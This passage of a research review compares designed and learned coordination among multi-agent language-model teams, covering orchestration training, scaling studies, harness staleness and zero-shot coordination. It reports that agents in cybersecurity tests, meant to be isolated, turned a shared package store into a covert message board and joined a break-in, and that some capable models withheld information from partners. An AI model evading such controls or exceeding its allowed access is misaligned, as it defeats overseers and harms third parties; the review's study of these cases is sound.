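Suppose the plan above earns 2.1, and the same plan with a small model for the arithmetic earns 2.3, because the answer is still right and costs less. Then $\Delta R$ is −0.2, and this comparison makes "small" more likely at that step without directly changing the rest of the plan. This method applies the older idea of difference rewards to a written plan. Rerunning altered plans takes extra computation, but the software can reuse the output of any agent whose input hasn't changed. Total token use in training rose by about 22%.

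COLLATOR averaged 90.7% on six tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding. AFlow averaged 85.3%, and a single agent that answered several times and took a vote averaged 86.8%. The best hand-designed arrangement, a tree of agents, reached 88.5%, but a randomly connected team reached 88.1%, so these tests are a weak measure of good structure. Scores on several are also close to the maximum. The comparisons between nearly identical plans mainly reduced token use, by between 10% and 32% on three tests, while adding about one point of accuracy.

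People still had to decide how to weigh token use against accuracy. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight $\lambda_{\text{tok}}$, token use on the general-knowledge test fell by 23%, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 72.2%. The plans that used fewer tokens and produced worse results could all still have passed the software's checks.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) leaves the planner fewer choices. The planner first splits the task into parts without information about the available workers. It then receives a short numerical summary of how well the workers suit each part, and picks one of five fixed ways to do that part: a single worker, several combined answers, a debate, a choice among candidates, or a review. A separate program picks the workers, using their results on a standard set of problems. A company can therefore add a worker by running it on those problems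 once, without retraining the planner. Separating the planner's two decisions also helps with credit assignment, because training can compare ways of collaborating while the division of the task stays the same.

### Strategies that a team writes for itself

Zou's teams learned strategies in readable English, and the paper prints them in full. Each strategy lists the phases of a discussion, the agents that take part, and their instructions. In one, every agent states the weakest point of the shared reasoning, a designated challenger looks for a missing case or an arithmetic error, and the team then decides whether to keep its answer.

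The mathematics team consisted of OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. As in AFlow, the models didn't change. For each of 15 practice problems, o3-mini spent six rounds reading records of the team's earlier discussions and proposing changes to the strategy. Any strategy that solved its own problem was then tested on five others. Zou kept ten strategies that together solved as many practice problems as possible, and left them fixed from then on. On a new problem, the team runs all ten, and o3-mini chooses the answer with the best written support.

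Zou trained a second team, with different models, on 25 science problems. Its results were much less impressive:

| | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Best member with equal computation | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Debate | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 57.3% | 71.2% |
| Three copies of one model, using the learned strategies | 56.0% | 70.9% |
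| Mixed team, using the learned strategies | 66.7% | 72.8% |

The mathematics team gained 8 points over its best member with equal computation, while the other team gained only 0.7. Both teams did better on average than debate and Mixture-of-Agents, two general hand-written methods, but Zou didn't match those methods' computation to the teams'. The three copies of one model had the same strategies as the mixed team, and so did the best member with equal computation, which played every role in turn. In mathematics, both of these did better than the best member alone but 8 to 11 points worse than the mixed team, so much of the mixed team's gain came from combining different models.

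On one competition problem, all three members of the mathematics team began with a wrong answer. o3-mini had found the key idea but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction. Such cases help explain how the team beat the 59.0% that a perfect judge would have scored by choosing among the members' separate answers. However, the team had ten discussions in which to find the right answer, while the judge had only one answer from each member.

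Because the strategies were in plain text, another copy of the model could also screen them. It read each candidate and rejected any that contained answers or facts from its practice problem. A human reader can find other weaknesses. Under one of the ten mathematics strategies, the team gives less weight to the third agent, DeepSeek, if it keeps disagreeing with the others. That may have been good advice about DeepSeek, but if a stronger model replaced DeepSeek, the team would be discounting its best member. An engineer who reads the strategy can delete that line, whereas the same tendency would be very hard to find in a network's parameters.

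### Designed surroundings

Some products leave the plan to the agents and give them a place to coordinate. *Swarm (/swarm)*, Google's documentation for a command in its Antigravity coding tool, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier that checks their work. Vercel, which sells tools to web developers, offers an experimental message board for agents that work in different tools. Claude Code and Codex also run agents in parallel. In all of these products, people decide what the agents can use, and the agents work out much of the rest.

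Users can loosen such limits. In *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (2026), a developer building software with Antigravity's subagents let them run any command without asking, so that the work would go faster.

Small details of the agents' environment can have large effects. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in the video game Minecraft in which 50 agents had a directory, shared files, private messages and three hours to "build a thriving civilization". The agents wrote rules, issued permits and kept a ledger of rations. An agent called Ada became the leader because it was first in the directory, which nobody had designed as a hierarchy. Despite these institutions, the agents didn't prosper. They cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds and spent much of their time in crowded shelters, short of food.

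Agents may also find unintended channels, and a rule against communication works only for the channels it covers. Zou writes that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. About 1,200 agents took part, and hundreds became involved in a break-in at Hugging Face.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, proposes that people design the markets in which agents with different owners trade, and give those agents identities and reputations that others can check. An agent could learn any strategy, but its partners would know which agent they were dealing with and how its earlier work had turned out.

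Reputation deters careless work only if a bad record costs an agent more than the carelessness saves. Suppose an agent saves 20 dollars by handing in a careless company profile, and the bad review then costs it 2 dollars on every later contract. Careless work pays if the agent expects fewer than ten more contracts. If it can return under a new name for free, careless work always pays. Market designers therefore have to make identities hard to replace, and they need reviewers who can tell good profiles from bad ones.

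### What a readable plan leaves out

Supporters of fully designed protocols can object that a readable plan may not explain why the planner chose it. In COLLATOR, the planner's instructions forbid comments and rationale fields. A reader can see that a medium model will do the arithmetic, but not whether the planner picked that model because it rated the sum as hard or because similar choices had earned reward.

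People can test the plan by changing one part, running it again and seeing what happens, as Chen and colleagues did thousands of times in training. Asking the planner for its reasons wouldn't settle the question, since a model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice. People also often care more about what a plan will do than about where it came from. For example, a company with confidential court files needs to know which agents will read them, and can require every plan to list the files each agent may open.

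This reply assumes that somebody reads the plan. On the general-knowledge test alone, COLLATOR wrote 1,531 plans, one for each question. The software checks that every agent has a duty, but not that the duty makes sense, and an agent may not follow it. Each of Zou's two teams reuses the same ten strategies on hundreds of test questions, and a person could read all 20 in an afternoon. A company that wants a new plan for every task would have to let software approve most of them and have people read only those that involve large spending or confidential files.

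### What fixed limits rule out

Advocates of learning worry instead that the limits exclude the best way to coordinate. COLLATOR's agents, for example, can't send a question back to an earlier step. If the agent that writes the comparison discovers that two companies have merged, it can't ask the agents that profiled them to start again. Cadet and colleagues let AFlow combine only six building blocks. It would likewise have been a mistake to restrict a chess program to the openings that humans already liked.

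One reason to set limits is that they make learning practical. Cadet and colleagues argue that a model with complete freedom to write workflows would mostly produce programs that crash or prompts that make no sense. With the building blocks, only 3% of the workflows failed to run. People can also widen the limits later, and Cadet and colleagues suggest using their results to design new blocks. However, a search over six blocks can't measure how much a seventh would have added. To find out, somebody has to suspect that the limits rule out better workflows and then test an alternative.

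Whether to keep a limit also depends on why it exists. Some limits, such as the six blocks or the ban on going back a step, exist to help a team perform better, and designers should drop them if the team does better without them. A spending cap or a ban on opening certain files protects the client, so a higher score is no reason to remove it.

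## Does designed structure keep its value as models improve?

Some structure exists only to improve a team's results, and people disagree about how soon better models will make it unnecessary. Those who apply the Bitter Lesson to coordination expect most hand-built structure to become a burden within a few model generations, because a rule written to make up for a weakness stays in place after the weakness has gone. For example, an instruction to check every revenue figure twice, written for a model that forgets to check, wastes money when a newer model checks without being told.

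Others expect organization to matter more, since people give better models bigger jobs, which have more parts that must fit together. They can point to the mathematical prover, whose written phases more than doubled the number of problems a strong 2026 model solved. A third group thinks one capable agent often does best alone, in which case it hardly matters whether teams are designed or trained.

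### Five ways to organize the same models

If models can outgrow teamwork, teams should help less on tasks that a single agent already does well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested this on six sets of tasks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest from the GPT-5 generation. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same and varied the model and the organization, which made 260 combinations. There were five kinds of organization:

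- A single agent does the whole task in one sequence of steps.
- Independent agents work in parallel without talking, and their answers go into one document without a vote or a check.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out parts of the task and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralized team, every agent can write to every other, and they debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its subagents can also exchange some messages directly.

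People designed all four kinds of team, and nobody trained the agents to work in them. The manuscript version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives average success rates for each set of tasks:

| Tasks | Single agent | A stronger team | A weaker team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
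| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |

The financial tasks divide naturally among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks are not naturally divisible in this way. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. The team's messages also used up part of its fixed budget.

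The budgets were only roughly equal, however. Kim and colleagues matched the number of steps and the tokens spent on reasoning, but they also report that centralized teams had almost the same success rate as single agents and less than a third as many successes per token. The teams must therefore have used far more tokens in total, so the matching must have left out part of what the agents read and wrote.

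### The 45% threshold

To find out when teams help, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. Leaving out a smaller term for duplicated work, the formula gives the effect of adding agents as

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P)\,N$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale, and $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The bracket reaches zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The formula predicts that adding agents will help when the single agent's success rate is below that level and hurt when it is above.

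Kim and colleagues checked this rule on the software and command-line tasks, with eight models on each. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of the 16 cases. However, each case used only 20 tasks, so a single task could move a score by 5 points. On the software tasks, every kind of team did worse on average than a single agent, so the simpler rule "never use a team" would also have done well there. The office tasks are an exception to the threshold, since decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

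The position of the threshold is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155. If the other number is held fixed, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. In Kim and colleagues' strictest check, which allowed for similarity among results on the same set of tasks, the −0.236 term was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor of success overall, but that mostly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for teams too. Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule" in the published article, which seems about right.

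The full formula explains only about 37% of the variation in success ($R^2$ = 0.373) among combinations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it. A much simpler formula, which includes only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. So the measurements of how the agents coordinated added almost nothing to the prediction of success rates. The full formula was more useful for choosing between organizations, picking the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a version based only on the model's ability.

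Kim and colleagues used the agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work their coordination failures caused, which they call error amplification. It was 17.2 times the single agent's level for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures don't count wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. But checking did help, since centralized teams lost track of an established fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16–25% for agents working alone. There is therefore some evidence for one piece of designed structure, a check between the agents and the final answer. The independent agents had no such check, or even a vote, so their results are a poor guide to what parallel work can achieve.

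The study's conclusions have changed as it has grown. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, January 2026) described an earlier version with 180 combinations and four sets of tasks. That version's formula had an $R^2$ of 0.513, and Kim and Liu concluded that smarter models would accelerate the need for multi-agent systems, provided that the organization suited the task. The title of the published article has almost the opposite emphasis. Adding two sets of tasks, software and command-line, lowered the $R^2$ to 0.373, and some patterns lost statistical significance, including the finding that overhead does more damage on tasks with many tools. Adding more sets might change the conclusions again.

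Teams could remain useful even if the threshold is real, because it depends on how hard a task is for a particular model. Suppose a single agent now completes the report on 20 companies 30% of the time, and next year's model does so 60% of the time. The client could then drop the team, or ask for a report on 200 companies.

### Eighty agents build a game

A task on which agents depend on each other's work is a harder test of organization. In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The prompt told some groups only to form teams and work together. It told others which teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In a third version, it made one agent chief executive and told the rest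 to take assignments from that agent.

The prompts made little difference, and every version led to bad games with confusing interfaces. The choice of model greatly affected how the agents worked together. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), respectively, but merged only a small share of them, and many conflicted with each other. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the experiment, merged most changes while its agents also worked on each other's files.

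This is good evidence that an organization chart in a prompt can't make up for a model's poor coordination. It is weaker evidence against designed protocols, because nothing forced the agents to follow the chart. A Contract Net harness would reject a report from an agent that didn't hold the contract, whereas an agent in the game experiment could ignore its chief executive. All the games were bad, so the experiment could hardly have shown that one organization makes better games than another. It's also unclear whether the newer models improved through practice in teams or just by becoming better programmers.

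### Bug-finding with and without a forum

In Anthropic's bug-finding experiment, agents depended on each other much less. The totals strongly favoured the 45 agents with a shared forum over the independent agents, but the two groups did very different amounts of work:

| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
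| Flaws in the core directories | about half of 266 | 21 |
| Core flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

Anthropic calls the two methods comparable within the core directories. Overall, the forum group seems to have done three times as well per token, but the independent agents had to stay in those directories, and about half of the forum group's findings came from elsewhere. The last row of the table still favours the forum, but with only 21 flaws in one group, the difference could easily be luck.

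The close results make sense because both groups used the same model and one flaw can usually be found without knowing about another, so an agent reading a given file gains little from the others. The forum's main advantage was the freedom to choose where to look, and a designer could have given the independent agents a wider area too. Assigned areas were also useful, since the forum group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

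The model also mattered. Agents running Opus 4.8 with the same kind of forum found 41 flaws. Anthropic predicts that groups that specialize and coordinate will eventually beat uncoordinated search, and the agents with the forum did build their own tools and specialize in types of flaw. If that prediction is right, designers could stop assigning search areas but would still have to provide the forum and a way to verify findings. In this experiment, the agents had instructions to review each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new.

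### Harnesses that go out of date

Model companies already tell their customers to expect some structure to age. OpenAI recommends rewriting project instructions and prompts for a new model, and Anthropic advises deleting instructions for checks that newer models make on their own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize MLE Agents*, cite both pieces of advice and call the problem "harness staleness". They measured it on 16 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, comparing three research harnesses built for such work with DeepSeek's own harness. The scores are the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal:

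| Harness | Time allowed | Older DeepSeek model | Newer DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 6 hours | 16.7% | 77.1% |
| ScienceFlow | 24 hours | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| MLEvolve | 12 hours | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 hours | 6.3% | 37.5% |

With the older model, two of the three specialized harnesses were slightly ahead. With the newer one, all three were behind, even though they had two to four times as much time. The early leads were tiny, since ScienceFlow's 25% is four medals and DeepSeek's 16.7% is an average of 2.7. With the newer model, MLEvolve trailed by 27 points and ML-Master by 40, gaps that are harder to attribute to chance.

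A second comparison used four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, with OpenAI's Codex as the standard harness. The specialized harnesses lost to Codex every time, but the gap didn't grow steadily. They trailed by an average of 19 points with GPT-5.5, then 48, 31 and 48 with the three later models.

The winning harnesses, Codex and DeepSeek's, are themselves hand-built, so these results are not a defeat for hand-built structure. Li and colleagues suggest that these harnesses win because the companies' models learned to work with them in training. An outside harness then has to beat one that the model was trained with. ScienceFlow took the lead only with the model its developers had used, which fits this explanation. If Li and colleagues are right, the results support the mixed position.

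The test may also have put the specialized harnesses at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues switched off any built-in knowledge about particular kinds of task. In its developers' own tests on all 75 competitions, ScienceFlow reached 70.2% with the older DeepSeek model, compared with 33.3% for the same model in DeepSeek's harness. ScienceFlow had more time and different hardware in those tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from its structure.

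### A handover rule that still helps

Li and colleagues' remedy is also designed. Two agents from different companies take turns in a shared workspace, and each hands over after at most five experiments. The next agent starts with an empty context but has all the code and results so far. In the last 15 minutes, one agent reviews the candidates and chooses which to submit. In six hours, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 78.2% of the 75 competitions, compared with 72.4% for Opus 5 alone. Opus 5 taking turns with a fresh copy of itself reached 76.0%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the fresh starts. All these systems had the same amount of time, though not necessarily the same number of tokens.

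The five-experiment limit shows how a rule's value can depend on the models. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker Kimi K3 and let Kimi start, the limit raised the share of medals from 56.0% to 66.7%, because it stopped Kimi from using up most of the six hours. When GPT started, the limit lowered the share from 77.3% to 70.7%. These are single runs, but they suggest that engineers should retest the rule when they swap models.

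### Specialized structure that still wins

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) found a case where specialized structure kept its lead. It tested single agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The specialized agent had a program that filed its observations by level and attempt and restarted the game after a loss. Its instructions also required it to keep a written account of how the game worked. A plain agent used the same model and could have organized its work the same way. Agents were scored out of 100, based on how many levels they completed and how few actions those levels took.

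| Model and reasoning effort | Plain agent | Specialized agent | Lead | Share of the plain agent's shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 53.2 | 25.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 71.1 | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8.3 | 79% |

Whether the structure lost value depends on the measure. Its lead in points shrank by two thirds, but the plain agent also had less room to improve. As a share of the points the plain agent missed, the benefit more than doubled. The specialized agent also became cheaper relative to the plain one, costing almost seven times as much to run at the top of the table and 1.7 times as much at the bottom. Some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

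Rodionov also separately tested the rule that agents should restart after losing. The rule was already in the game's instructions, but when a program restarted the game automatically, a general agent closed 34% to 60% of its gap with the specialized agent. Moving a rule from the prompt into code can therefore improve performance, even when the agent already knows the rule. The game-building experiment used organization charts only as prompts.

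### Tasks made for workflows

Perhaps teams look unhelpful because researchers test them on tasks that don't need a team. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests used in 20 studies of automatically generated workflows. Of the 121 times these studies used a dataset, 85 involved single mathematics questions, short factual questions or small pieces of code, which one competent agent can handle in a single pass.

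They then compared a generated workflow with a single agent, using the same small model and the same computing budget:

| Questions | Single agent | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| About long documents | 48.0% | 40.5% |
| About financial reports | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| About long documents, hardened | 12.3% | 51.6% |

The workflow lost on both original datasets and won by 39 points on the hardened one. Guo and colleagues harden a dataset by bundling several questions about one document into a single task, bundling questions that each concern a different document, or hiding the right document among decoys. The material then no longer fits comfortably into one agent's context, and the agent has to decide what to read and in which order.

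This comparison partly favors the workflow by design, because the hardening adds exactly the difficulties that a workflow is meant to handle. The workflow scored higher on the hardened tasks than on the original ones. The samples and scoring differ, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the hardening clearly handicapped the single agent much more than it made the questions themselves difficult. For bundled questions, a few lines of ordinary code could remove the handicap by separating the questions and giving each to a fresh agent. If those agents did as well as the single agent did on the original questions, they would score about 48%, close to the workflow's 51.6%.

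Guo and colleagues call the reversal an "existence result", meaning that such tasks exist, and make no claim about how common they are. Real jobs can take this form. The company report, for example, combines questions about 20 different sets of documents, and a client may want them answered in one report even though they would be easier to answer separately.

Their main experiments, also on hardened tasks, make a fairer comparison by giving the single agent the same tools and skills as the workflow. The workflow beat that agent by 11.4 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 16.8 points with a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. So on tasks that suit workflows, a better model gained more from the structure, at least at this small scale. Training several of the smaller model's roles together added another 5.0 points, which is less than the workflow had already gained without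 training. But this doesn't compare learning with human design, because a model wrote the workflows.

### When one agent is enough

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of agents in its June 2025 post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its main argument is that actions contain unstated decisions. If one subagent draws the background of a game while another draws the main character, each may pick a sensible style that clashes with the other's. Nobody wrote either decision down, so sending more messages may not prevent the problem. Cognition recommended a single agent with one continuous history, and a separate model to compress that history when it gets too long.

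Evidence since then has mostly supported the narrower claim that teams need to justify their cost. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies and found that many had compared a team with one quick attempt by a single agent. The team beat that single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them it no longer did better once the single agent could make several attempts and combine them.

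One of the nine studies shows what happened. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, which looks like a success for teamwork. But a simple vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time, and the vote was much cheaper. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate among $K$ agents over $T$ rounds uses as many tokens as

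$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers, where $r$ is the answer's share of the combined length of the question and answer. For five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, that is 20 answers.

*PACE* also contains a simple model of how discussion can become harmful as agents improve. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a fraction $p$ of the agents start out right, the round changes that fraction by

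$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

This is positive only when $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is 75%. Agents that are right 60% of the time improve to 66% after a round of discussion, while agents that are right 90% of the time drop to 84%, because they have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to spoil. However, $a$ and $b$ may change from one model generation to the next. A better model might be harder to talk out of a right answer, which would lower $b$ and raise the threshold.

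The case for a single agent is strongest when that agent can have all the information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same relevant evidence, messages between them can't add any. Exchanging messages can still be a way to use more computation on the problem, but then it should be compared with other ways of using that computation. A team can gain information only if its members start with different evidence, for example because the material is too large for one context, or because different companies own it and won't let one agent read everything.

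More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight language models in groups whose members could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to coordinate, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had the skill but didn't cooperate. Both o3 and o3-mini date from early 2025, so the percentages are old, but the finding still counts against the idea that coordination will improve on its own as models get smarter.

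### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares designed with trained coordination over several generations of models. An experiment that did would need four successive models from one company and five arrangements of each:

- a single agent that can make repeated attempts
- a team with a protocol that engineers wrote for the oldest model and never changed
- a team whose protocol engineers revise for every new model, in a fixed number of working hours
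- a team with the same tools and a prompted lead, but no protocol
- a team that has trained together with those tools

Every arrangement would get the same total number of tokens per task, including those used for messages. The researchers would report the costs of training and engineers' time separately, because a company can spread both over many jobs.

The researchers would need two sets of tasks, one that stayed the same throughout and one that they renewed for each model so that a single agent always succeeded about 30% of the time. Without the second set, a team's advantage could shrink just because the tasks had become too easy. Both sets should include work that divides neatly, like the company profiles, and work where each discovery changes what to do next.

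If the unchanged protocol fell behind on the renewed tasks while the revised one kept up, design would still be worthwhile but would need regular maintenance. If the trained team pulled further ahead of the revised protocol with each new model, Sutton's pattern would hold for coordination too. If the single agent caught up with every team even on the renewed tasks, Cognition's advice would apply much more widely.

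The experiment would also have to be far larger than most of those above. To reliably detect a difference of $d$ between two success rates near $p$, researchers need roughly $16\,p(1-p)/d^2$ tasks for each arrangement. For a difference of 5 points at a success rate of 50%, that is 1,600 tasks, or somewhat fewer if every arrangement gets the same tasks. With 1,600 tasks in each of two sets, testing five arrangements on four models would take 64,000 runs. At 2 dollars a run, that would cost 128,000 dollars, not counting any training.

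## Can agents coordinate with partners they have never met?

Such an experiment would keep every team inside one company. But an agent working on the company report might have to hire a legal-research agent that another company built, and the two would have no practice together. That is a problem for learned coordination because much of what agents learn in a team is specific to that team.

Agents that learn together learn conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left, and it works only if everyone follows it. Claus and Boutilier's pairs of agents, for example, split about evenly between two equally good solutions, so if the agents had swapped partners at random, about half of the new pairs would have failed to coordinate. A written protocol also contains conventions, but a new agent can read them before it starts.

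### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two players who can't communicate. Each picks one of ten levers, and they get paid only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

In a simple coordination game, two agents each choose one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and chance determines which. If two agents from separately trained pairs then meet, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that a stranger can single out, but agents that train with a fixed partner learn to avoid it because it pays less.

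An agent needs very little confidence in a stranger to prefer the tenth lever. Suppose the stranger picks it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The tenth lever then earns $0.9q$ on average, and any other lever earns $(1-q)/9$. The tenth is better when

$$0.9\,q > \frac{1-q}{9}, \quad\text{that is, when } q > \frac{1}{9.1} \approx 0.11$$

Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for the general problem of getting agents built separately by different developers to work well together the first time they meet. The developers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what to do in any particular game. Self-driving cars from different firms face this problem when they meet in traffic.

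Their method, Other-Play, trains each agent to do well with a partner that may have labelled everything differently:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their average reward, and $\Phi$ is the set of all relabellings $\phi$ that leave the game unchanged, such as renumbering the nine equal levers. In training, each agent sees the levers under its own random numbering, so an agent that always picks "lever 3" matches its partner only one time in nine. The tenth lever keeps its number under every renumbering, so both agents learn to pick it.

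Hu and colleagues proved that when labels carry no meaning and all developers use Other-Play, none can do better by switching to another method alone, and no other stable choice of methods gives them a higher score. But a person has to tell the algorithm which relabellings leave the task unchanged, which is easy in a game about choosing levers and much harder in a task such as a lawsuit.

### Hanabi with strangers

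Researchers often test zero-shot coordination with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players take turns playing cards, discarding them or giving hints about a colour or number, and try to build five coloured stacks in order. A perfect score is 25. Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired each agent with the others from its method:

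| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score equally well with their training partners, but ordinary self-play almost completely fails with strangers. One agent would hint a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would take it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents many such codes because the five colours are interchangeable, like the nine levers.

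Twenty members of a board-game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, although the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of its own kind. High scores with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method are therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

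### Language models that talk to each other

The Hanabi agents had only hints, but language models can ask what their partner means. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by giving two agents the same maze with about half of the squares hidden from each. The agents could talk freely but had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than when one agent had both halves of the map. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The mistake was hard to notice because the start, (1,1), and the exit, (5,5), are the same in either order.

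A clear opening message prevented much of this trouble. OpenAI's o3 tended to begin by defining its coordinates and asking for the missing squares, in effect writing a small protocol on the spot. When o3 opened the conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 means reaching the exit. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, they averaged 0.62, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style.

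Agents can't always talk first, though. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. If Bob always guesses, and they read the light the same way with probability $q$, signalling beats removing the wall only when

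$$10q - 10(1-q) > 5, \quad\text{that is, when } q > 0.75$$

Strangers have no reason to be confident that they will interpret the light the same way, so Alice should pay for the wall, which guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", although it had noted that the choice was arbitrary, while GPT-5.2 described "dog" as the natural meaning. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 points.

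*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* also tested a designed remedy, a short text that developers could agree to put in all their agents' prompts. It instructs agents to avoid any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention, meaning one they could swap for an equivalent. Agents given this text consistently removed the wall. But in games where they had time to develop a convention together, it made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

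### Programs written for strangers

Most of those results come from models that are about a year old. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with newer ones. The researchers gave a coding agent the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would play well with unknown partners. During that time, it could test the program only against copies of itself. The researchers then paired the finished programs with programs from separate runs and from other companies' models.

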